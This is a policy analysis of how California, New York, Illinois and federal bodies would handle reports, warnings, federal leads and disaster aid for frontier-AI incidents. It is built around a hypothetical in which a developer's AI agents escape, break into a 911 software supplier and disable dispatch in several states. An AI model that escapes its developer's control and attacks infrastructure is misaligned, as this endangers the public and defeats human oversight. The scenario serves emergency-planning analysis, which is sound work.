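Federal equivalence is a rule by which meeting a designated federal reporting standard counts as meeting the state one. It is the states' own remedy for duplication. California's version appears in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, and it works in four steps:

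1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
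3. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with California's reporting section. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation, which it must do if the standard no longer qualifies.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.

Cal OES can designate a guidance document, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding on any developer that opted in. A large developer that missed a federal report would then presumably risk California's civil penalty, even if no federal agency could punish it.

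California's version is flawed for an emergency agency because nothing in the section requires the developer to send Cal OES a copy of the federal report. If a federal office did not pass the report on, the state could have less information than before. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy at the same time as they file with federal authorities. California could add the same requirement in one sentence, and complying would take developers almost no extra work.

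Illinois goes further than California in two ways. Its agency "shall" designate qualifying federal standards, while California's and New York's offices "may" do so. Compliance with a designated standard also counts as compliance with the whole Act, not just the reporting rules. But the federal standard must require independent audits substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, which makes qualifying much harder.

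It is unclear whether Cal OES has designated anything, but there is no obvious candidate. CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days, but the law covers cyber incidents and would miss a model that helped somebody build a biological weapon. It is also meant to protect infrastructure generally, not to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Another possibility is the framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, under which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq (2026) describes this framework as voluntary and concerned with review before release, not incident reports afterwards. For now, a developer should assume that it has to file with each state separately.

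### Compliance costs and convergence

Critics of AI rules in Illinois argued that the rules would add to a patchwork of laws that could stifle innovation, the radio station Cities 92.9 reported. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, is narrower. It describes the 72-hour deadline as a "marked departure" from California's law and concludes that New York has created "another unique state standard".

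Supporters reply that the laws are nearly the same. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, said so to Cities 92.9. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three states use "the same core regulatory template". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of an "emerging consensus" that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

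For incident reporting, the supporters have the better case. Sending one form to four offices is a minor expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It is harder to decide within 72 hours, in the middle of a crisis, whether an ambiguous event qualifies, with a possible penalty of $1 million or more for getting it wrong. New York's law creates that burden by itself, and Illinois adds little to it. The critics have a stronger case when a state adds a new requirement. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such mandate in the country according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and those will cost far more than sending another copy of a report. Costs would also rise if later states changed the definitions, because a company would have to make a separate legal judgement for each state.

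*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument for requiring reports, but it does not explain why developers should have 15 days in one state and three in another.

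Some companies and legislators hope that matching state laws will lead to a national one. In this approach, sometimes called "reverse federalism", states agree on a common set of rules and Congress later adopts it for the whole country. OpenAI supports the idea in substance. When it called for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026, it suggested that the states were laying the foundation for a possible "national standard" while Congress had yet to provide one, Engadget reported. Hochul had made a similar claim when she signed the RAISE Act, saying it built on California's law to create a "unified benchmark", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

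The approach appeals to developers because it offers one set of rules without a long wait for Congress, and to a state because its law may become the national model. But it depends on states copying each other closely, and New York and Illinois have already improved on California's deadline. Copying also spreads mistakes, because all three states use the definition under which Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable. A federal law based on their common text would leave it unclear whether a similar breach had to be reported.

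## Which federal body leads

No single federal body leads the response to every AI incident. For cyber incidents, a 2016 presidential directive divides the work among three bodies. The offices that the Trump administration set up or renamed in 2026 deal with AI specifically, but they mostly work on policy, testing and prosecution, and their founding texts contain very little for states. In the test case, Cal OES and Vermont's emergency agency would both want federal help on the first morning, before anyone knew that AI agents had caused the outage.

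### What a lead does

A federal lead is the federal body responsible for coordinating a given part of the national response. It brings the agencies together, gets them to agree on who does what, and notices what nobody is doing. The role is easy to confuse with three others:

- **Command** is the power to give responders orders, which stays with the incident commander at the scene.
- **Regulatory authority** is legal power over a company. In 2026, for example, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A lead may have no such power.
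- **A contact point** is the office that a state calls. It can pass a message on without coordinating anything.

A state whose dispatch system has failed first needs a federal point of contact. It needs a lead agency soon afterwards, when several agencies start asking it for the same information.

### The division for cyber incidents

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 in July 2016. It defines a cyber incident by its effect on computer systems and data, not by who caused it, so a break-in by AI agents counts. The directive names three federal leads:

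- The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, leads on the threat. It gathers evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to stop them.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads on the affected systems. Its cyber agency, CISA, now does this work, which includes helping victims recover and finding others at risk.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support, by pulling together what the intelligence agencies know.

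An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to public health and safety, the economy or national security. A nine-day failure of 911 dispatch in 12 states would almost certainly qualify. For a significant incident, federal agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which each agency keeps control of its own people.

The directive tells federal agencies to be ready to work with state and local governments, and the coordination group can include them. But the directive does not guarantee any state a place in the group or require anyone to keep governors informed. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in December 2016, is more practical, describing what states do in a cyber incident and listing federal offices that victims can report to.

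Parts of both documents are out of date. CISA's draft update of the plan, published for comment in December 2024, kept the same three leads, so a final version along those lines would change little for a state. The directive names a centre for intelligence support, but the intelligence office announced in August 2025 that it would fold that centre into other units. Executive Order 14409, the main AI security order of 2026, mentions neither document, so it does not expressly replace them.

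The division does not fully suit the test case because it assumes an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Here the attack comes from a company that may be willing to help but may also face prosecution or lawsuits. The FBI would want evidence from the company's engineers, while the counties would want to know how to get their software back. Lawyers worried about what the engineers tell the FBI could easily delay their help to the counties.

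The directive also covers only cyber incidents. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, or gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, none of the three leads would have a role under the directive unless computer systems were also at risk.

### The AI bodies of 2026

The table below compares the federal bodies whose work is closest to AI incidents. None of the available descriptions of their mandates includes a duty to inform states.

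| Body | Basis | Main task | What it offers states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | No stated role or contact |
| National Security Agency (NSA), as judge of AI models | Executive Order 14409 | Decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities, using classified tests | No stated role or access to results |
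| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement of 4 October, and a charter | Coordinate federal AI policy and report within 120 days | No role in the announcement |
| Justice Department task force | Attorney general's memorandum, 13 October | Coordinate federal AI cases | No reported role or contact |
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Commerce Department decisions | Test AI models | No reported role or contact |

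President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions states once. It gave CISA 30 days to help "State and local authorities", along with operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, which may include the advanced models where appropriate. The tools could help a county find a weakness before an attack, but the provision does not specify whom the county should call during one. The Congressional Research Service says the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for the tools. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget either.

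The clearinghouse could still help in the test case. If the agents had exploited an unknown flaw in the supplier's software, other suppliers might have the same flaw, and someone would have to coordinate the repairs. The order directs the clearinghouse to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A state that runs its own 911 network could argue that it is such an operator.

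The order's arrangements for testing models, including the voluntary 30-day access before release, would probably help less. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. Agents still in training might be months from release, so the NSA may never have seen them. Any NSA assessment would cover only cyber capabilities and might be hard to share. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the classified process will keep many security professionals at infrastructure companies from learning the results. The same would apply to most state emergency staff. Secrecy is useful because adversaries could learn from published tests which attacks the government can detect, but a short unclassified warning about how a model behaves would reveal much less than the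 tests.

The **Super Intelligence Force** sounds most like a federal lead. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Accounts differ on the Force's legal basis. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September directed its formation. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describe that order as a change of terminology and say the Force followed five days later.

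Trump announced that the Force will coordinate the federal government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. His announcement, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) prints in full, does not include states among these groups.

The charter, a copy of which Politico obtained, is more relevant to emergency managers. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's reporting, the Force will examine emergency services and other sectors and propose ways to improve the response to threats. It will last only 120 days, until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, unless the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, extends it or moves its functions to another agency.

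The Force is therefore better placed to recommend a federal lead than to act as one. Townhall reports that it will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government. If it recommends such a duty, states will need to know whether they would receive the notices too. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. States have little reason to write the Force into their emergency procedures if it could disappear in February.

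The **Justice Department task force** has a narrower job. MeriTalk reports that it organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, and serves as the department's main contact with the Force and other agencies. All its listed members, including the FBI, are part of the department. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it at the start of an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. ExecutiveGov reports that they can skip this step when there is an imminent threat to public safety, so the task force should not delay an urgent FBI response.

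The task force could help states indirectly. If FBI offices in several states opened separate investigations into the outage, the task force could combine them, and a state might then have to hand over its server records only once. But state officials may be wary of the task force because it took over the staff and open matters of an earlier group whose work included challenging state AI laws.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the most relevant expertise. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models before and after release. When the Commerce Department gave the centre its previous name in June 2025, it described the centre as industry's primary point of contact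 in the federal government for testing, but states had no equivalent contact.

The centre is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more money. For a state in an emergency, the more immediate problem is whether the centre has any staff available to respond.

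### Whom the states would call

On day 1, Cal OES would see a cyber incident of unknown origin. It would sensibly call CISA about the failed systems and the FBI about the intruder. Vermont would make the same calls, but to different regional staff. The FBI's Albany office covers Vermont, its San Francisco office covers the developer's home city, and a Texas office would cover the servers. FBI headquarters would have to connect the three offices. FEMA might also be involved if counties ran short of ambulances or radios.

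California has an advantage because Cal OES's cybersecurity centre already deals with these agencies. Vermont's smaller government would depend more on whichever federal official answered first. The directive helps a little by requiring the first federal agency that learns of a cyber incident to notify the other relevant agencies quickly, so Vermont should not have to find the right one by itself.

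After day 2, when the developer learns that its agents are responsible, the states' questions become harder:

| Question | Who could probably answer |
|---|---|
| Which systems are affected, and how can they be restored? | The software supplier, with help from CISA |
| Has the intrusion stopped? | The supplier and the developer, with the FBI checking both accounts |
| Do other products have the same flaw? | CISA and the Treasury's clearinghouse |
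| Could the agents continue if the developer stopped the training run? | The developer's engineers |
| Has this kind of model behaved this way before? | The developer, and possibly CAISSI or the NSA |

The answer to the fourth question could determine whether a county can safely reconnect its dispatch system. A federal tester that had examined an earlier model could judge whether the developer's answer was plausible, but that judgment could not replace the company's logs.

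None of the federal texts above gives state emergency offices a direct way to reach the developer's engineers. New York and Illinois will collect company contacts from January 2027, but California, where the developer is most likely to be based, will have no such list. In the first hours of an incident, these contacts may be more useful than any of the new federal AI bodies.

### One contact or several leads

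The argument for a single federal contact is that a state knows little when an incident begins. A state duty officer who has to choose among CISA, the FBI, CAISI and a temporary White House group may call the wrong one, or call all of them and repeat the same account each time. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) calls for clear accountability in federal AI leadership, with safeguards for critical infrastructure.

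*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency, to protect models and data centres from cyberthreats. This would help if thieves stole a model, but it would help less in the test case, where the attack comes from a model and the victims are 911 centres.

The argument against putting an AI office in charge is that AI can cause incidents that have almost nothing else in common. The Department of Health and Human Services knows about outbreaks, and the Department of Energy knows about power grids. An AI office leading the response to both outbreaks and grid failures would have to ask those departments what to do, which would delay the response, perhaps by hours. It might also take charge of incidents that turned out not to involve AI.

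This is a good argument against a single federal lead, but states could still have a single federal contact. One office could answer every call from a state, record the facts once, and bring in the health, energy or cyber lead as the cause became clearer. County 911 centres work similarly, since callers do not need to choose between the police and the fire service before they dial.

CISA is probably the best choice for that contact. It already works with state and local governments, and the directive gives it responsibility for affected systems. The Force may not last beyond the winter, the Justice Department task force exists to bring cases, and CAISSI is too small to staff a desk around the clock. CISA would need a dependable way to reach the health agencies about a biological threat, and an agreement that CAISSI would keep someone who understands AI models on call. CAISSI does not currently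 have the money to do that.

### Exercises

In June 2024, CISA ran its first AI tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented incident. More than 50 AI specialists from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia and worked out how they would share information after a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA ran a second exercise that September, using a financial services scenario, at the offices of Scale AI, an AI data company in San Francisco.

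CISA used both exercises to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025 with help from about 150 specialists. The playbook explains what AI companies and users can voluntarily tell CISA about an incident or a vulnerability, and what CISA may do with the information. In its accounts of this work, CISA emphasises federal agencies, companies and foreign partners. Neither exercise was billed as joint with state emergency agencies. Both took place before the Force, the clearinghouse or any state reporting law for frontier developers existed.

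CISA could run a joint exercise through Cyber Storm, its long-running national cyber exercise in which states take part, by adding an AI developer to the scenario. The most useful test would be to give a state officer only the information Vermont would have on day 1 and time how long the officer takes to reach one of the developer's engineers by phone.

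## How warnings pass between states and Washington

The states and the federal government have no dedicated channel for sharing AI warnings. Officials would have to use the networks that already carry information about hackers and terrorists, and some of those networks have weakened. Federal funding for the largest network open to local governments ended in 2025. The law that protects companies when they share threat data expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

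### Reports, indicators and assessments

A "warning" can be any of three kinds of document, which travel by different routes.

| | Incident report | Threat indicator | Intelligence assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What happened, and why the law requires a report | Technical data that others can act on, such as a hostile server's address | Analysts' judgement of who is responsible and what may follow |
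| Why someone sends it | A law requires it | Usually by choice, to help others defend themselves | Officials need it for a decision |
| Usual channel | The office that the law names, such as Cal OES | MS-ISAC, CISA and state cyber centres | Fusion centres and federal intelligence offices |
| Main limit on sharing | Confidentiality rules in the law | Markings that the sender chooses | Secrecy classification and rules on police intelligence |

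In the test case, an indicator would be the most useful of the three to a dispatch centre because a technician could block the address at once. An assessment would help a governor decide whether to prepare for a second wave.

AI agents may make indicators less useful. Human hackers often reuse the same servers and tools, so blocking addresses seen in earlier attacks can stop later ones. Agents that improvise a new method for each target would leave fewer repeated traces. Defenders would then need descriptions of how the agents behave, and systems built to exchange addresses are poorly suited to sharing them.

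### MS-ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a membership network run by a non-profit, the Center for Internet Security. When one member encounters a new threat, MS-ISAC alerts the others. Cybersecurity Dive reported in mid-2026 that MS-ISAC's data come from security software on about 400,000 devices, a service that blocks harmful websites, and nearly 1,100 sensors that watch networks for intruders. Members can also use a round-the-clock operations centre.

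Federal support for MS-ISAC began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and membership was free. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half the network's budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). MS-ISAC then began charging fees.

Cybersecurity Dive gives the results some eight months later:

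| | When federal funding ended | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |

Membership fell by about 70 percent. Cost was only one reason members left. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky instead decided that membership was not worth the price. Some former members may also have made little use of the service when it was free.

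Small governments are the least able to afford a new fee. Of the 1,592 MS-ISAC members with annual budgets below $25 million, only 254 received free or discounted membership. Federal cyber grants can now pay for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, but a small county still has to win a share of the grant.

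The Center's own review, *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, finds a "minimal" effect on the quality of its threat intelligence. The Center has an interest in that finding because it sells memberships, but sensor numbers have dipped only slightly, which supports it. The greater loss is probably in who receives the alerts, since nearly 13,000 organisations have dropped off the membership list.

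CISA presented the change as a move to direct support through grants, free tools and its own experts. But the administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA itself by about $707 million, or 30 percent, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill, covered in GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026), would restore MS-ISAC's federal funding.

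Some states now pay for all their public bodies to belong to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). In April 2026 Cal OES began offering free enrolment to every public body in California, according to CalChiefs' notice to the state's fire chiefs, *Announcing Free MS-ISAC Services for California Public Sector Entities!* (2026). By November, sixteen states had memberships that covered every level of government.

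Even after a statewide purchase, a Californian body must sign up, name a contact, join the state's cybersecurity task force, and complete a security self-assessment every year, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. It must also work through the state's list of basic protections. These conditions are sensible, but a rural water district with no computer staff may never meet them. Help with an incident is available only "as resources allow".

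Coverage also depends on each state's next budget. Texas bought MS-ISAC membership for more than 6,000 public bodies, but only through November 2026, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

### Fusion centres

A fusion centre is a state or local office where police, homeland security and federal staff pool threat information. States and cities set up most of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and there are now about 80. They pay for the centres from their own budgets and from federal homeland security grants, so the centres vary widely in size and skill. Federal agencies also lend staff. In a 2014 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted nearly 300 federal staff at the centres.

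The most important federal partner is the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which posts officers to the centres and gives the centres access to classified networks. In July 2025 the department planned to cut that office from about 1,000 employees to about 275. It paused the plan after police organisations and Jewish groups objected. If the department revived the cuts, small states would probably suffer most, because a federal officer may be their only daily link to classified intelligence.

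There is little evidence that fusion centres work. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of their reports to Washington. It found many of them late, poor or unrelated to terrorism, and could not identify one that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the investigation was out of date and ignored the help that the centres gave to local police. That reply has some merit, because the subcommittee mainly studied information sent to Washington, and an AI warning would often have to go from Washington to the states.

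Later reviews were more favourable but did not settle the question. Staff of the House homeland security committee concluded in 2013 that the centres were valuable but worked together unevenly. The 2014 audit found that the centres' capabilities had improved, and that federal officials could not reliably account for the grant money spent on them. Measures of capability are weak evidence of results, because a centre can have good plans and staff with security clearances without ever having stopped an attack.

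Civil liberties groups also object to the centres. The American Civil Liberties Union has warned since 2007 that they collect information on people who are not suspected of crimes. In 2009 Missouri's centre circulated a paper that associated supporters of minor presidential candidates with militias, and the state withdrew it after protests. In 2022 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, called for much stronger federal oversight. Defenders point out that each centre must have a privacy policy, and that federal rules require reasonable suspicion before a federally funded criminal intelligence database can hold information about a person. The critics' main point is that these rules matter only if somebody checks that the centres follow them.

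An AI incident raises fewer of these concerns if the centre handles only server addresses and details of software flaws, but it raises them again if a developer hands over logs that contain its customers' conversations.

A fusion centre's ability to recognise an AI incident depends on who works there. California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), part of Cal OES, places its own cyber specialists in the state's fusion centres to exchange reports. Cal-CSIC's service guide described the procedures for this as still "in development" in May 2026.

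### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share threat indicators and defensive measures voluntarily. Confusingly, it has the same initials as the agency CISA. Its recent history is one of short extensions:

- **30 September 2025:** the Act expired.
- **12 November 2025:** Congress revived it until 30 January 2026.
- **3 February 2026:** a spending law renewed it to 30 September 2026 and covered the earlier gap retroactively, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains.
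- **September 2026:** another temporary measure moved the end date to 11 December, reported DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its version in November, when MeriTalk published *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

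The Act limits a company's liability for sharing and protects what it shares from disclosure under freedom of information law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) notes that the disclosure protection covers data a company gives to a state. So the developer in the test case could send Cal OES the addresses its agents had used with little fear of being sued for it or of a newspaper obtaining the list.

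The protection covers the sharing of information but not the break-in itself, so counties could still sue over the outage. It applies only to indicators and defensive measures, and an engineer's explanation of why the agents escaped may be neither. The safeguard for legally privileged material appears to apply only when a company shares with the federal government. A cautious lawyer might therefore let the company send a state the technical data but not the analysis that explains it.

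Information sharing could continue if the Act lapsed again. During the 2025 gap, companies lost the liability, disclosure and antitrust protections, along with the limits on how regulators could use the data, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. Congress later made the renewal retroactive, but a lawyer advising during a gap could not count on that. If the test case had begun on 5 December 2026, the Act would have expired at the end of day 7 of the nine-day outage, and the developer's lawyers would have had to reconsider their advice during the response.

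### Where a report to Cal OES can go

SB 53's permitted recipients are the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies." The list leaves out counties, MS-ISAC and companies that might be the next victims. It probably leaves out other states too, since "state agencies" most naturally means California's.

Both the attorney general and Cal OES may forward reports. Before doing so, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. Public safety can be a reason to forward a report or to withhold it. A report that describes an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker, but withholding it could leave a hospital exposed. The Act sets no method or deadline for weighing these risks. California's public records exemption does not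 bind federal agencies, so Cal OES would probably want a confidentiality agreement before forwarding a report to them.

Cal OES can send warnings beyond the short list of recipients. Under a separate California statute, the cybersecurity centre "shall provide warnings of cyberattacks to government agencies and nongovernmental partners". Staff could keep the developer's report confidential and write a short warning that described the danger without revealing the company's secrets. SB 53 does not forbid this. However, the statute covers only cyberattacks, so a report about a model that had helped someone make a pathogen would need another route.

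**AB 979**, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, adds another channel. It requires the cybersecurity centre, by 1 January 2027, to produce an AI cybersecurity playbook that draws on CISA's. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to share information about threats and vulnerabilities they know of in those services, and others may do so voluntarily.

The confidentiality clause could defeat part of the law's purpose. Only state employees and approved state contractors may receive threat indicators or defensive measures shared under the playbook, "notwithstanding any other law". On its face, this stops the centre from passing the data to a county, another state or the federal government. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have representatives in the centre, but they are not state employees, so they apparently could not see the data either. The clause should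 reassure vendors, and it protects information about weaknesses in the state's systems. An exception for urgent warnings would preserve most of both benefits.

The AI Cyber Defense Program, which Newsom announced on 10 August 2026, is mainly about defence. It directs the cybersecurity centre to use AI to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. Each state agency must appoint an AI cybersecurity officer, and local governments are to get better access to advanced tools. The officers could become useful recipients of warnings. The announcement did not give a budget or change who may see an SB 53 report.

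Federal agencies largely decide for themselves whether to send AI warnings to states. SB 53 cannot bind them, and neither the 2016 cyber directive nor the June 2026 executive order requires them to send such warnings. The 2015 Act comes closest, because it requires agencies to have procedures for sharing indicators outside the federal government. The House defence bill would also require them to maintain the capability to share indicators in real time. An agency could comply with both and still decide not to warn a state about a particular model.

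### From San Francisco to Vermont

In the test case, the fastest warning would probably come directly from the software supplier, without passing through government. The supplier knows its customers and could tell every dispatch centre on day 1 to disconnect, even if it did not know that AI agents were responsible.

MS-ISAC could also send an alert on day 1. If an affected county in another state were a member and reported the intrusion, the alert could reach members in Vermont within hours. A dispatch centre that was not a member would depend on a state official, a CISA adviser or the local fusion centre to forward it.

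The best information would become available on day 2, when the developer learned what its agents had done. The developer could then describe the agents' methods to CISA and Cal OES, and either agency could send a warning towards Vermont. But sharing this information so early would be voluntary, and the developer's SB 53 report might not be due until day 35. Even a prompt warning would be too late to prevent the first failures. It could still stop a technician from reconnecting to a supplier whose systems the agents were still in, but only if someone in Vermont had the dispatch centre's telephone number and did not rely on email.

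## What counts as a disaster, and who pays

Most federal disaster money reaches a state only after the president makes a declaration under the Stafford Act. The president can declare an emergency or a major disaster, and a major disaster declaration makes far more aid available. A nine-day failure of 911 dispatch would meet the legal definition of an emergency but probably not of a major disaster, however much it cost.

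### Emergencies and major disasters

*42 USC 5122* defines an emergency as "any occasion or instance" on which, in the president's judgement, state and local governments need federal help to save lives, to protect property and public health and safety, or to reduce or avert the threat of a catastrophe. The definition lists no causes, so a president could reasonably apply it to a software failure that put lives at risk by stopping a county from sending out its ambulances.

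The definition of a major disaster is narrower. The event must be a "natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane, earthquake or drought, or else "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The president must also find the damage severe enough to warrant this level of aid. Because the second category applies "regardless of cause", it could cover some AI incidents, such as an explosion caused by agents that broke into a refinery's control system. The test case involves no fire, flood or explosion, so it would not meet this definition.

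The Congressional Research Service found the same gap for terrorism. *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* notes that past attacks counted as major disasters partly because they caused fires and explosions, and that an attack without either might not qualify. A pathogen made with an AI model's help would raise the same doubt.

Congress could close the gap, since it has used broader wording elsewhere. The law before the Stafford Act defined a major disaster more broadly, until Congress narrowed the definition in 1988. A later term in *6 USC 701*, "catastrophic incident", includes man-made disasters that severely disrupt infrastructure, the economy or government functions, which fits a large software failure well. But the term does not release Stafford Act money, and the same section keeps the older definitions of an emergency and a major disaster.

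| | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any occasion on which the president finds that federal help is necessary | Natural catastrophes, and fires, floods or explosions from any cause |
| Governor's request | Necessary, unless the main responsibility is federal | Always necessary |
| Aid to governments | Emergency work | Emergency work and permanent repairs |
| Aid to individuals | Grants for housing and other needs, and crisis counselling | The same, plus legal services, unemployment aid and case management |
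| Minimum federal share of emergency work | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Initial cap | $5 million | None |

An emergency declaration would cover much of what a county needs during the outage, such as extra ambulance crews and borrowed radios. Replacing the dispatch system afterwards would count as permanent work, which only a major disaster declaration can fund.

The $5 million cap applies to federal aid for a single emergency. Vermont would stay below it even if its entire $6 million loss were eligible, because the federal share would be $4.5 million. California would reach it at about $6.7 million in eligible costs. The president can exceed the cap if there is a continuing and immediate risk to lives, property or public health, the state needs more help immediately, and no one else will provide it in time. The president must then report to Congress.

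### The request and the decision

FEMA's regulations, in the eCFR's *The Declaration Process*, set out how a governor asks for a declaration:

1. The state and FEMA usually assess the damage together. This can take weeks, but an emergency request does not require it.
2. The governor activates the state's emergency plan and finds that the event is beyond the capability of the state and its local governments.
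3. The governor sends the request through FEMA's regional administrator. A request for a major disaster declaration is due within 30 days of the incident. An emergency request is due within five days after the need becomes apparent, and no later than 30 days after the incident.
4. FEMA makes a recommendation, and the president decides.

The president may declare an emergency when a governor has requested a major disaster declaration, but may not declare a major disaster when the governor has requested only an emergency declaration. A governor who is unsure which to request therefore has some reason to ask for a major disaster declaration, though it takes more paperwork. In the test case, Vermont's need is apparent on day 1, so its emergency request is due by day 6 unless FEMA grants an extension. The death that officials discover on day 20 probably does not restart the five-day deadline.

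FEMA's rules may be a greater obstacle than the deadline. The agency recommends an emergency declaration only if all other resources and authorities are inadequate, and it normally doesn't recommend one where another federal agency could respond without it. Officials could argue that CISA and the FBI can do so. But the rules allow a declaration for significant needs that other federal programmes leave unmet, so the state's best reply would be that neither agency pays for ambulances or dispatchers' overtime.

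The exception for matters of mainly federal responsibility also lets a president declare an emergency without a governor's request. Presidents used it after the Oklahoma City bombing, which destroyed a federal building, and after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A break-in at a private supplier of county software is a weaker case, but it would be stronger if a foreign government had directed the agents or if they had also entered federal systems. FEMA must consult the governor if practicable, but the governor has no veto.

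Federal help can also come faster through the military. In the immediate aftermath of an incident that may later qualify for a declaration, FEMA can direct the Defense Department to restore essential public services temporarily. The governor has 48 hours to ask, and the work can last up to ten days. The regulation is mainly meant for clearing debris and wreckage, so sending military cyber specialists to a dispatch centre would stretch its usual purpose. But 911 is plainly an essential service, and ten days would cover the whole outage.

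### The damage arithmetic

When a governor asks for a major disaster declaration, FEMA weighs the cost of damage to public bodies against the state's population. *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026) explains that FEMA treats the estimated cost of aid as the most important factor in recommending Public Assistance, its main programme for governments and non-profits. Each year FEMA sets a damage indicator, the amount per resident that it thinks a state can bear by itself. The indicator was $1.94 in fiscal year 2026. It rose to $2.01 on 1 October, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), a summary of official notices.

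FEMA multiplies the indicator by the population in the last ten-yearly census. The 2020 census gives these results:

| | California | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 39,538,223 | 643,077 |
| $2.01 × residents | $79.5 million | $1.29 million |
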